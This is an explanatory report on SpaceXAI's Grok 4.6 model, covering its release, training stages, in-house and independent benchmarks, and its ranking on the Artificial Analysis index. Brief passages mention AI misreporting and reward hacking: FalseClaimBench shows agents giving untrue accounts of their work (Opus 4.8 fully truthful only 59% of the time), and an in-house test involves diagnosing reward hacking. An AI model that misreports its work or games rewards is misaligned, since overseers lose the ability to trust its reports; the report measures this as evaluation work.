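# Grok 4.6: SpaceXAI's August 2026 Model for Long-Running Agents

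## The August 2026 release and the terms needed to judge it

Grok 4.6 is a large language model, a program that learned to produce text, including computer code, from a very large body of it. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released it on 12 August 2026, mainly for use as an agent. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps. It uses tools, for example to open files or run commands, and acts on the results. SpaceXAI, outside testing firms and early users have all published evidence on how well Grok 4.6 does this. Their numbers don't fully agree, partly because they used the model under different conditions.

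SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) says the model is intended for researching a topic, analyzing information, making changes across a codebase (all the source files of a program), and turning an idea into a finished application or document. The company's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers training, test results and safeguards. It also says SpaceXAI does not intend the model to make high-stakes decisions in medicine, law, finance or safety-critical systems without human oversight. The company reissued the card on 17 August with corrected results for four tests, so figures copied from the first edition may be out of date.

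On the first day, developers could use Grok 4.6 in Cursor, an AI coding assistant, and in Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own coding agent, which runs in a terminal (a window for typed commands). They could also call it through the API, which lets other programs send requests to the model, at prices starting from $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. Gateways such as OpenRouter, Vercel and Cloudflare, which give access to many companies' models through one connection, also offered it, and it became the default model in SpaceXAI's add-ins for Word, PowerPoint and Excel. SpaceXAI planned to bring it to the ordinary Grok apps on the web, phones and X later, so the early reports come mostly from people using it for work.

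### SpaceXAI and Cursor

SpaceXAI was called xAI when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. In May, Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become SpaceXAI, according to China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The same day, the company used the new name to announce that its rival Anthropic had signed up to use its Colossus 1 supercomputer. SpaceXAI is a trading name of X.AI LLC.

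Cursor is a coding assistant that dates from 2023 and helps programmers write and debug code. People also use the name for the company that makes it, a San Francisco startup legally called Anysphere. In April 2026 SpaceX said it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it, and in June it committed to the purchase, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026).

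SpaceX's purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August 2026, two days after the release of Grok 4.6. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) attributes that date to SpaceX's regulatory filing. Cursor's notice that the purchase was complete refers to Grok 4.6 as a model "which we released Wednesday", meaning 12 August. Earlier reports conflict on whether SpaceX already owned Cursor. In early July, Axios's *Scoop* treated the acquisition as complete, while Peers's *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, published the same week, correctly called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary".

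Those two days matter little for judging the evidence. Cursor announced the model jointly with SpaceXAI in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, and the training used anonymized data on how people work in Cursor. Cursor also sells access to the model and runs CursorBench, one of the coding tests on which SpaceXAI reports scores. Regardless of who held the shares that week, a CursorBench result for Grok 4.6 is a developer's result on its own test.

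Ownership mattered to Cursor's customers because they also used other companies' models there. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service.

### Earlier Groks and the summer's rivals

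SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 five weeks after Grok 4.5, which it launched on 8 July for coding, agent tasks and office work. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* describes Grok 4.5 as the first model Cursor had built for more than software engineering. Musk called it "an Opus-class model", comparing it to Anthropic's Opus line, and said it was faster and cheaper.

The figures in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) support the claim of token efficiency better than the claim of equal performance. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, Grok 4.5 used an average of 15,954 output tokens per task, against 67,020 for Claude Opus 4.8, but solved 64.7% of the tasks, against 69.2%. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work scored by comparing pairs of finished documents, SpaceXAI lists ratings of 1085 for Grok 4.3, 1526 for Grok 4.5 and 1753 for Grok 4.6.

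Most of the competing models that August were also new. OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of a family of three. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June, announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and general access on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026). Anthropic had been selling Claude Fable 5 since 9 June and Claude Opus 5 since 24 July. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates the model as no more capable than Fable 5 overall, though better on particular tests. Two other competitors came from China, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max.

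SpaceXAI left Opus 5 out of the results table in its launch announcement, although Anthropic had released the model 19 days earlier. Grok 4.6 comes first in three of the table's ten tests: two office tests, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, and a legal benchmark. SpaceXAI does include Opus 5 in the model card, where it beats Grok 4.6 on the two office tests by 96 and 138 rating points, leaving Grok 4.6 ahead only on the legal benchmark.

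The card lists Fable 5 as "Fable 5 (max, with fallback)". "Max" is its highest effort setting, and "with fallback" means that another model answers when a safety filter flags a request. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, but with filters added to make it safe for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the filters flag certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training one model on another's output. At launch, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it began sending the flagged biology requests to that model instead.

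A Fable 5 score can therefore combine the results of two models. Suppose the filters stop Fable 5 on 10 tasks out of 100, and the stand-in solves 4 of those 10. The published score is then 4 points higher than if every refusal counted as a failure, and probably somewhat lower than Fable 5 would reach without filters. The effect should be largest on tests that include security work and close to zero on spreadsheet tests. Anthropic makes the hand-over optional on its API, and without it a flagged request fails.

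SpaceXAI also applies the "with fallback" label inconsistently. When Anthropic ran Frontier-Bench, a test of command-line work, it used Opus 4.8 as the fallback for both Opus 5 and Fable 5. SpaceXAI labels only Fable 5 this way in the card and omits the label from the launch table. SpaceXAI says that it never falls back to other models itself, so a Grok 4.6 score should come from Grok 4.6 alone.

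### One agent run, step by step

SpaceXAI's launch page for Grok 4.5 includes a sample prompt to find and fix the bug in a one-line JavaScript function for the median, the middle value of a list. The function sorts the list and returns the item at the position "length divided by two". The sample is a single request, but a developer could also give the job to an agent, with the function in a file and a few tests beside it.

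The run starts with the harness, the software around the model, such as Grok Build or Cursor's agent. The harness sends the model general instructions, a list of the tools it may use and the developer's request, all as tokens. The model can only output text, so it can't open a file directly and must output a request for the harness to do it. The harness opens the file, adds the contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

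One fault is now visible. Half the length of a three-item list is 1.5, and no item has that position. The model changes the code to round down and has the harness run the tests. One test fails because the function returns 10 for the list 10, 9, 1, when the right answer is 9. JavaScript's sort compares numbers as text by default, which puts 10 before 9. The model adds a rule for sorting by size and also handles lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle items. The tests pass. The model then writes a short explanation with no further tool request, so the harness ends the run.

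The trajectory is the full record of this work, including the reasoning, the tool calls, the failed test, and the final answer. People who study agents read trajectories because a pass mark doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A model that never ran the tests and got the function right by luck would earn the same mark.

Each time the harness calls the model, it sends the growing record of the job so far. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once, and for Grok 4.6 that is 500,000. The median job would use a small fraction of it. A job that lasts hours, with long files and pages of test output, can fill it, and then the harness has to cut or summarize earlier material. Sending the record repeatedly also explains why agents use so many tokens. If the first request takes 3,000 tokens and each later one adds 500, five requests total 20,000 input tokens,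 although the longest is only 5,000.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. Grok 4.6 has four levels, low, medium, high and xhigh, with high as the default in Cursor, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). Grok 4.5 had no xhigh level. On the median task, a model at low effort might fix only the position. At xhigh, it might work out the sorting fault before editing the file, which avoids a failed test but uses more reasoning tokens.

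### Model, harness and effort

A benchmark score measures a model, a harness and an effort level together, so "Grok 4.6 scores 70%" is incomplete without the harness and effort level. On the median task, the same model could well submit the half-repaired function if its harness had no tool for running tests, and it might not need a second attempt if it used more effort. A change in any of the three can change the ranking.

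SpaceXAI gives Grok 4.6 results at both high and xhigh for four tests in the card:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Harness | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | Everyday coding in Cursor | Cursor's agent | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | mini-swe-agent | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| EEBench | Circuit and chip design | Grok Build | 53.0% | 60.0% |
| CADBench | Computer-aided design of parts | Grok Build | 87.8% | 88.4% |

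Raising Grok 4.6's effort setting from high to xhigh added seven points in circuit design and about one point or less everywhere else. Even a one-point gain can change a ranking. Fable 5 scores 70.5% on CursorBench in SpaceXAI's launch table, which puts it ahead of Grok 4.6 at high but behind it at xhigh. The same change in order occurs on EEBench, where Fable 5 scores 54.2%.

Effort labels aren't comparable between companies. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists five levels for Fable 5, with max above xhigh. In most of its charts, SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.6 at high, its second-highest level, with rivals at max. This may put Grok 4.6 at a disadvantage, but the names don't indicate how much reasoning a model does at each setting. Tokens or dollars per task are a better guide.

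The best evidence on harnesses comes from Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's launch page for that model has two sets of results on DeepSWE. On version 1.0, each model ran in its own maker's harness, and Grok 4.5 solved 62.0% of the tasks against 55.8% for Opus 4.8. On version 1.1, the testing firm Datacurve ran the models in one shared harness, mini-swe-agent, and Grok 4.5 fell to 53% while Opus 4.8 rose to 59%. Fable 5 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 also rose, by three or four points.

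The benchmark version changed along with the harness, so the nine-point drop can't be attributed entirely to the harness. Still, SpaceXAI's own software probably accounted for a good part of Grok 4.5's first score. The new version may have suited Grok 4.5 less, but it would be odd for a revision to help three models and hurt the fourth that badly.

Testing in Grok Build is useful to people who plan to work there, while people who will plug the model into their own software learn more from a shared harness. Mixing both kinds of score in one column is a problem, and SpaceXAI's launch table does this. Its DeepSWE figure for Grok 4.6 comes from mini-swe-agent, while its figure for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, comes from Grok Build.

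Cursor and SpaceXAI have since trained a successor, Grok 4.7, on a larger base model. Cursor reports that it scores 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1 at extra high effort. Grok 4.6 scored 70.8% at the same setting, but on CursorBench 3.2, so the difference between the scores doesn't show that the newer model is worse.

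## What SpaceXAI says about training, and its in-house tests

SpaceXAI has published less than a page on how it trained Grok 4.6. The account gives the order of the training stages and the kind of data used in each, but almost no quantities. It's still enough to guess where the improvement over Grok 4.5 came from. The company also reports several tests that it wrote or ran itself, and Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 on two of them.

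### Pretraining and the 1.5T family

SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.6 as the latest in its "1.5T-scale model family", which began with Grok 4.5. The company doesn't define the figure, but it almost certainly means 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Musk put Grok 4.7, which has a larger base model, at 2.1 trillion parameters, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis treats Grok 4.6's parameter count as undisclosed on its page *Grok 4.6*.

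Even a confirmed total parameter count wouldn't be enough to work out how much computing Grok 4.6 needs per token. Cursor and SpaceXAI built Grok 4.5 as a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Grok 4.6 very likely works the same way, because SpaceXAI lists mixture-of-experts code among the software it tried to speed up for the new model. SpaceXAI doesn't say how many parameters are active at a time.

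In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, and picks up grammar, facts and programming languages as it does. SpaceXAI used publicly available data, data it generated internally and other data it had secured the rights to. The pretraining data end in January 2026, the same cutoff that SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives for the older model. The matching scale and cutoff suggest that SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 on its existing pretrained model instead of pretraining a new one, though the company doesn't say so outright. If Grok 4.6 was built that way, the differences between the two Groks come from the later stages.

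### Supplemental training

SpaceXAI calls the next stage supplemental training. A stage like this usually continues pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. For Grok 4.6, it ran longer than it had for Grok 4.5 and used an improved optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of data.

Part of the training data came from other models and covered reasoning and advanced technical concepts. Developers use such data because human writing often leaves out intermediate steps, such as the false starts behind a textbook proof. A model can write out every step, in as many variations as the developer wants. SpaceXAI also added what it calls high-quality engineering data, presumably to strengthen the model in the technical fields where it would work as an agent.

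The anonymized Cursor data belongs to this stage too. Ordinary public code mostly shows the finished program, while a record from a coding assistant can show what the developer asked for, which files the agent opened, what it got wrong and how the developer corrected it. Cursor said Grok 4.5's training used trillions of tokens of this data. Neither company has given a figure for Grok 4.6.

Some of the supplemental data dates from as late as June 2026, but Grok 4.6 may not know the news up to June. An exercise that a model wrote in June may well be about calculus rather than recent events. For events after January, it's safer to give the agent a search tool.

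SpaceXAI doesn't name the models that generated the data, which matters more than it would for most companies. In its dispute with Cursor, OpenAI cited Musk's acknowledgment under oath that xAI had used OpenAI outputs to train Grok, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). OpenAI's terms forbid this. The acknowledgment isn't evidence about Grok 4.6, whose generated data may have come entirely from SpaceXAI's own models, but the card doesn't show whether it did.

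How much Cursor's users knew about the use of their data is also unclear. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which predates Grok 4.6, gave xAI zero points on whether it told users that it trained on their data. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* covers a concern that Cursor engineers had in the summer of 2026. The concern arose during the development of Grok Bot, a personal AI agent, not Grok 4.6.

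### Imitation, then reward

Supplemental training adds to a model's knowledge but doesn't make it a reliable agent. SpaceXAI next used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate selected examples of good work. The examples were trajectories that Grok 4.5 produced at different effort levels, in different harnesses, and on science, software and office tasks. They should teach the new model how to request a tool in each harness, how much to reason at each effort level, and when to stop.

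A student model can copy the mistakes of the older model that teaches it, so SpaceXAI had models screen the trajectories and remove the problematic ones. Screening can make the examples better than the teacher's average work. If Grok 4.5 solved a task in six attempts out of ten and the screen removed the four failures, Grok 4.6 would be trained only on the six successes. SpaceXAI doesn't say what counted as problematic, how many trajectories it removed, or which models did the screening. Any fault those models couldn't recognize would have stayed in the training data.

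The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. Unlike imitation, RL can make a model better than its teacher. SpaceXAI trained the model on office work, general coding, and purpose-built environments for web development, computer-aided design and kernel optimization. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU), and faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. The reward signals came from both people and automatic sources.

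Cursor explained more about this stage when it announced Grok 4.5. The tasks had to be so difficult that even leading models failed at them, because a model learns little from a task it always solves. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries the same task several times, and training compares the better attempts with the worse ones. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there's nothing to compare. To get enough hard tasks, Cursor's engineers specified a problem and a way to verify the solution, then left large groups of agents to build and test the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

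Grok 4.6 presumably used the same system, though SpaceXAI doesn't say so. The company does say the model began to test its own work more on long runs, a behavior this kind of training could produce.

### Missing quantities

SpaceXAI gives no figures for the computing power, training time, cost or number of tokens behind Grok 4.6, or for the number of reinforcement learning tasks, so "longer" supplemental training could mean 10% longer or ten times as long.

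SpaceXAI disclosed slightly more about how it trained Grok 4.5. It used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, though calculating the total computing would also require knowing how long the chips ran. The company also named its methods of cleaning data, which Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* quotes: removing duplicates, scoring quality and selecting by subject. For Grok 4.6, it mostly uses adjectives such as "curated" and "high-quality" instead of naming methods.

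SpaceXAI doesn't give scores from between the training stages, which would be the most useful of the missing numbers. It says only that the model showed "strong performance and improved behavior" after supervised fine-tuning. Without intermediate scores, outsiders can't tell whether a gain came from the longer supplemental training, the new examples or the reinforcement learning. Another lab couldn't use the account to reproduce the model, or even to decide which changes were worth copying.

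### The inference-speed trial

SpaceXAI gives much more detail about a trial in which Grok 4.6 worked on its own software. The company asked an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during development) to speed up its own chat inference, the process of running a finished model to answer requests. The model could experiment freely, but it had to verify that a change made the whole system faster before opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

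The model worked through 297 candidate optimizations in five hours. They involved the mixture-of-experts code, the attention code (which relates each token to earlier ones), kernel scheduling and communication between chips. The model opened seven pull requests, and three of those changes now run in the system that serves Grok's chat users.

Together, the three changes raised throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, by 3.1% in prefill and 1.5% in decoding. During prefill, the model processes the prompt and can work on many tokens at once. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. With these gains, about 970 chips could do the prefill work that previously took 1,000, and about 985 could do the same for decoding.

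These gains are small, but they are worth money to a company that runs a chatbot at this scale. They are also more convincing than a benchmark score in one way, because SpaceXAI trusted the code enough to put it into production. The rule about verifying the whole system seems to have mattered too, since the model discarded several changes that had looked good in microbenchmarks, which time one piece of code in isolation. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 2% of the total time saves only 1% overall, and even that can disappear if the new version slows down something else.

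The trial is weaker as evidence that Grok 4.6 speeds up AI development, which is how SpaceXAI presents it. SpaceXAI reports no comparison with a human engineer, Grok 4.5 or a rival model given the same five hours. It doesn't say what happened to the other four pull requests, how much work its staff put into reviewing the code, or how much computing the experiments used. It reports one trial and doesn't say whether there were others that went worse.

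### Three tests of AI development work

The card includes three in-house benchmarks for the same sort of work, all run in Grok Build, which in August meant SpaceXAI's terminal agent. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that Cursor has since taken that name too. Both Grok models ran at high effort. Most rivals ran at max, but GPT-5.5 ran at xhigh, as did GPT-5.6 Sol in the MTS eval.

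| Model | MTS eval | InferenceEval | KernelBenchInternal 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 61.1% | 46.9% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 57.1% | 41.3% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 43.0% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1% | 44.1% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| Kimi K3 | — | 39.8% | 41.0% |

The MTS eval tests agents on tasks modeled on the daily work of SpaceXAI's engineers. MTS probably stands for "member of technical staff", a common job title at AI companies. An agent might have to repair training infrastructure, check training data, write a new test or diagnose reward hacking, which is when a model in training finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task. Each agent gets a fixed budget of time and tokens.

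Grok 4.6 leads Grok 4.5 by four points, but the test has only 29 tasks, so the lead is worth roughly one task. If each task were simply pass or fail, the margin of error on a score near 60% would be about 18 points either way. The uncertainty in comparing the two models is probably smaller, because they faced the same tasks, but SpaceXAI doesn't publish it. Outside testers often publish the uncertainty in their scores; Vals AI's *Grok 4.6*, for example, gives the model's overall score as 71.82%, plus or minus 0.75.

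The rivals' scores are another reason for caution. Claude Opus 4.8 beats its successor, Opus 5, on the MTS eval, though Opus 5 does better on every other test where the card gives scores for both. Chance or a poor fit with Grok Build seems at least as likely an explanation as Opus 5 being worse at this work. SpaceXAI also leaves refused tasks out of the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol refused two, and counting them as failures would lower its score to about 48.5%.

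InferenceEval bases its tasks on changes that SpaceXAI's engineers had to make to the company's own inference software. The agent gets a frozen copy of the code from before the change and must write a working patch. Some tasks require a new kernel, others fixing the scheduler or rearranging a calculation without altering a single bit of the result. Hidden tests compare the patch's output with the exact expected values. Another hidden test checks that the patch works with the rest of the system, and if it fails, the score from the earlier tests drops to zero. The graders also check that the patch does what the task required.

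InferenceEval measures how well a model writes difficult code without feedback. SpaceXAI deliberately kept the agents from verifying their results, whereas verification was the main requirement in the inference-speed trial. Grok 4.6 comes first, but only eight points separate it from last place, and SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of tasks.

For KernelBenchInternal, the agent receives a model written in PyTorch, a standard AI programming library, and must write faster kernels to replace parts of it. The new code has to compile and give the right answer before it is timed. The baseline already uses TF32, a number format that gives up some precision for speed, so an agent can't beat it just by switching to TF32. The score combines correctness with the size of the speedup, so 37.2% is not the share of tasks solved.

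Grok 4.6 made its largest gain, 7.5 points, on this test after training in environments built for kernel optimization. SpaceXAI doesn't say how closely those environments resemble the test. Grok 4.6 still comes fourth, almost 11 points behind Opus 5. Including the test suggests that SpaceXAI wasn't trying to report only flattering results, as does the August revision of the card, which moved the test to a harder set of tasks.

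### Lower scores for search and factual accuracy

Grok 4.6 scored lower than Grok 4.5 on two tests. One is DeepSearchQA, where each question requires several searches and a combined answer, which graders compare with a reference answer. Grok 4.5 scored 85.3% and Grok 4.6 scored 81.6%, behind Opus 4.8 at 84.8% and GPT-5.5 at 87.8%. Outside researchers created the benchmark, but SpaceXAI ran its own implementation. The decline is awkward because SpaceXAI promotes the model for researching a topic, and the company offers no explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 75.0%, also scored well below its predecessor, although it ran at high effort rather than its maximum. SpaceXAI's version of the test may put newer models at a disadvantage.

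The older Grok's score of 85.3% comes from the first edition of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July. The 20 July revision lists 38.4% instead, with 40.7% for Opus 4.8. Both numbers match those models' scores on RelBench, a database test on the previous page of the card, so someone almost certainly copied the wrong results. SpaceXAI went back to 85.3% in the Grok 4.6 card. Anyone who relied on the 20 July revision would conclude that Grok 4.6 had more than doubled its predecessor's score.

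The Factuality test measures how often a model makes an unsupported or invented claim in a single answer, which the company calls the hallucination rate. A separate grader compares the answer with known or retrieved facts. The rate rose from 0.98% for Grok 4.5 to 1.7% for Grok 4.6. The rate was 1.1% for GPT-5.5 and 3.4% for Opus 4.8.

That's an increase of about 70%, from a very low level. SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of questions, so we can't tell whether the increase is real. With 1,000 answers, the number of bad ones would have risen from 10 to 17, which could easily happen by chance. With 10,000, it would have risen from 98 to 170, which would be hard to explain by chance.

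The 1.7% rate comes from an in-house test and doesn't show how often Grok 4.6 is wrong in general. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, the model at xhigh answered only 46% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of about 40%. The 1.7% and 40% rates don't contradict each other, because the tests use different questions and scoring. But users with obscure questions should expect more errors than the in-house figure suggests.

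### Checking a test that only its author can run

SpaceXAI hasn't published the tasks for the MTS eval, InferenceEval, KernelBenchInternal or Factuality. Keeping tasks off the public web helps keep them out of training data, so a model is less likely to repeat a memorized answer instead of solving the task.

However, it doesn't stop test material from getting into training through the developer's own data. Cursor admitted in July that the training data for Grok 4.5 had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor didn't know how large the advantage was, so it left the benchmark out of that announcement and removed the data from training for future models. InferenceEval could have the same problem, since its tasks come from SpaceXAI's code and part of the training data came from inside the company. SpaceXAI doesn't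 report checking for overlap between the two.

The in-house tests are most useful for comparing Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5. Both models come from the same company and worked in the same harness, and Grok 4.6 improved on all three tests of AI development work. A single gain of four points on 29 tasks could be luck, but three gains are harder to dismiss. Rankings against other companies' models are less reliable, because SpaceXAI chose the tasks and built the harness. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest rivals at the time, was not included in any of the three tests.

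SpaceXAI also chooses which tests to repeat, and it gives no Grok 4.6 result for FalseClaimBench, an in-house test it reported for Grok 4.5. The test compares what an agent says it did with the actual state of the files. Grok 4.5 gave a fully true report 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. This may be the most useful test in either card for people who leave an agent alone for hours.

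## Overall rank on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

SpaceXAI and much of the press compared Grok 4.6 with its rivals using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into one score. The model scored 61 in August, two points behind first place. On the current version of the index it scores 31, which is below average for its price range. Both scores are correct, but they differ because Artificial Analysis replaced almost all of the tests in between.

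### How nine tests become one score

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and uses the same harness for every model on a given test, unlike SpaceXAI's launch table, which mixes harnesses. But it doesn't run every model at the same effort level. Grok 4.6's August score is for high effort, according to SpaceXAI, while Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at max.

The index was at version 4.1.1 when Grok 4.6 came out. Artificial Analysis listed nine evaluations for that version, one of which, AA-Omniscience, contributes two scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the weights below in June for version 4.1, and the August update did not change them.

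| Test | Kind of task | Weight | Grok 4.6 | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office work | 20% | 1753 Elo | 12.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 16% | 88.4% | 14.1 |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service for a bank | 14% | 50.7% | 7.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12% | 44.1% | 5.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 8% | 46.2% | 3.7 |
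| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Not inventing answers | 4% | 60.3% | 2.4 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% | 53.0% | 4.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions | 6% | 93.5% | 5.6 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% | 81.0% | 4.9 |
| CritPt | Physics problems | 6% | 19.7% | 1.2 |

The last column multiplies each score by its weight, and the results add up to 61.0. This total is a reconstruction because the scores come from two dates. The first three are from the launch-day results of Artificial Analysis (2026). The rest are from the firm's current page for the model, which reports results at xhigh effort and uses slightly revised versions of AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR. The August scores on those tests may have been slightly different, but the total suggests they were close.

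GDPval-AA results are Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other. Artificial Analysis has to convert these ratings to the same scale as percentages before averaging them together. For AA-Briefcase, its other Elo-rated test of office work, the firm subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The same formula converts Grok 4.6's GDPval-AA rating of 1753 to 0.627, or 62.7%. The firm very likely used this formula for GDPval-AA in August too, because it produces the correct index total.

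Grok 4.5 had a GDPval-AA rating of 1526, so Grok 4.6 gained 227 points. Divided by 2,000, that is a gain of 11.35 percentage points, which the 20% weight reduces to about 2.3 points on the index. Grok 4.6 gained five points overall, so almost half of its improvement came from this one test.

Because the tests are weighted differently, how much a model gains on the index depends heavily on which test it improves on. Ten more percentage points on Terminal-Bench would add 1.6 points to the index, while ten more on CritPt would add only 0.6, even though that would mean solving 50% more physics problems. Office work, command-line work and customer service together make up 50% of the score. This suited Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI had trained mainly as an agent. A physicist choosing a model would do better to look at the CritPt score alone.

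### The August ranking

Grok 4.6 tied for third place with GPT-5.6 Sol at 61, behind Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had 60, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经's *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026). The article also reports that Grok 4.3 was in 17th place in May.

Grok 4.6's result looked slightly better in SpaceXAI's announcement. The launch table omitted Opus 5, which the model card included, so Grok 4.6 appeared to be one point from the top. Six days earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had launched version 4.1.1 of the index and named Opus 5 the leader with 63.

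A one-point gap is probably not meaningful. Artificial Analysis published the score of 61 without a margin of error for the index. It did mention confidence intervals for GDPval-AA, the test with the largest weight. On that test, it couldn't distinguish Grok 4.6 from Fable 5 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, and only Opus 5 was ahead.

Rounding alone makes a one-point gap hard to interpret. Scores listed as 61 and 62 could be 61.4 and 61.6, or they could be almost two points apart.

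The scores also change when a test is repeated or regraded. Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% on τ³-Banking in August, but Artificial Analysis now lists it at 43.3%, apparently at a higher effort level. That drop would have lowered the model's August index score by one point, putting it level with Kimi K3. Its two results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were much closer, at 88.4% and 88.0%. Most of the tests probably vary more like Terminal-Bench than τ³-Banking, but one bad run on a test with a 14% weight is enough to change the ranking.

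The choice of grader also affects scores. In the August update, Artificial Analysis began using a newer AI model to grade three of the tests and switched to a corrected version of τ³-Banking. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between Grok 4.6 and first place.

The order of Fable 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol in August was close to random. Opus 5 has a better claim to first place because it also leads clearly on GDPval-AA, though its two-point lead on the index would be weak evidence alone. Grok 4.6's five-point lead over Grok 4.5 is much harder to explain by noise, especially since Grok 4.6 also did better on most of the other tests SpaceXAI reports.

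The Vals Index provides a partial check. Vals AI gives Grok 4.6 a score of 71.82%, plus or minus 0.75. This score can't be compared directly with the 61 on the Intelligence Index because the firms use different tests and scales, so the margin is more useful here. If two models each have a margin of 0.75 and the errors are independent, the margin on the difference between them is about 1.1. A one-point gap on the Vals Index would therefore also leave their order unclear.

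### Musk's "objectively #1"

On launch day, Musk wrote on X that "Grok 4.6 is objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost" (Terzo, 2026, *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6*). The article's headline shortened this to "Objectively #1" in AI, which is a different claim, and a false one, because two models scored higher on the index that day. Musk seems to have known this. *Grok 4.6 vs 4.7*, a blog post by Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, says Musk was open about at least one competitor being ahead on intelligence.

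The full claim is harder to test because Musk didn't say how much weight to give each of the three qualities, but it has some support. Artificial Analysis placed Grok 4.6 on the Pareto frontier for intelligence and cost, meaning no other model was both cheaper and better. Grok 4.6 cost the firm $0.84 per index task, the same as Kimi K3, and scored slightly higher.

A Pareto frontier can include many models, so being on it doesn't make a model number one. Grok 4.5, which cost $0.31 per task in July, delivers more than twice as many index points per dollar as Grok 4.6. Opus 5 is the better choice for people who care mostly about intelligence. Grok 4.6 comes first only for people whose priorities fall somewhere in between, and there is no objective way to decide how much weight to give intelligence and cost.

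Speed doesn't clearly support the claim either. Artificial Analysis now rates Grok 4.6 as slower than average, at 12.8 minutes per task against a median of 11.7. That measurement came later and used longer tasks and some newer rivals, so it doesn't show that the model was slow in August.

Musk's claim is sensible if it means that Grok 4.6 was close to the best models at a much lower price. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) argued the day after the launch that price was becoming a decisive advantage for many users, and that AI companies were no longer competing on intelligence alone.

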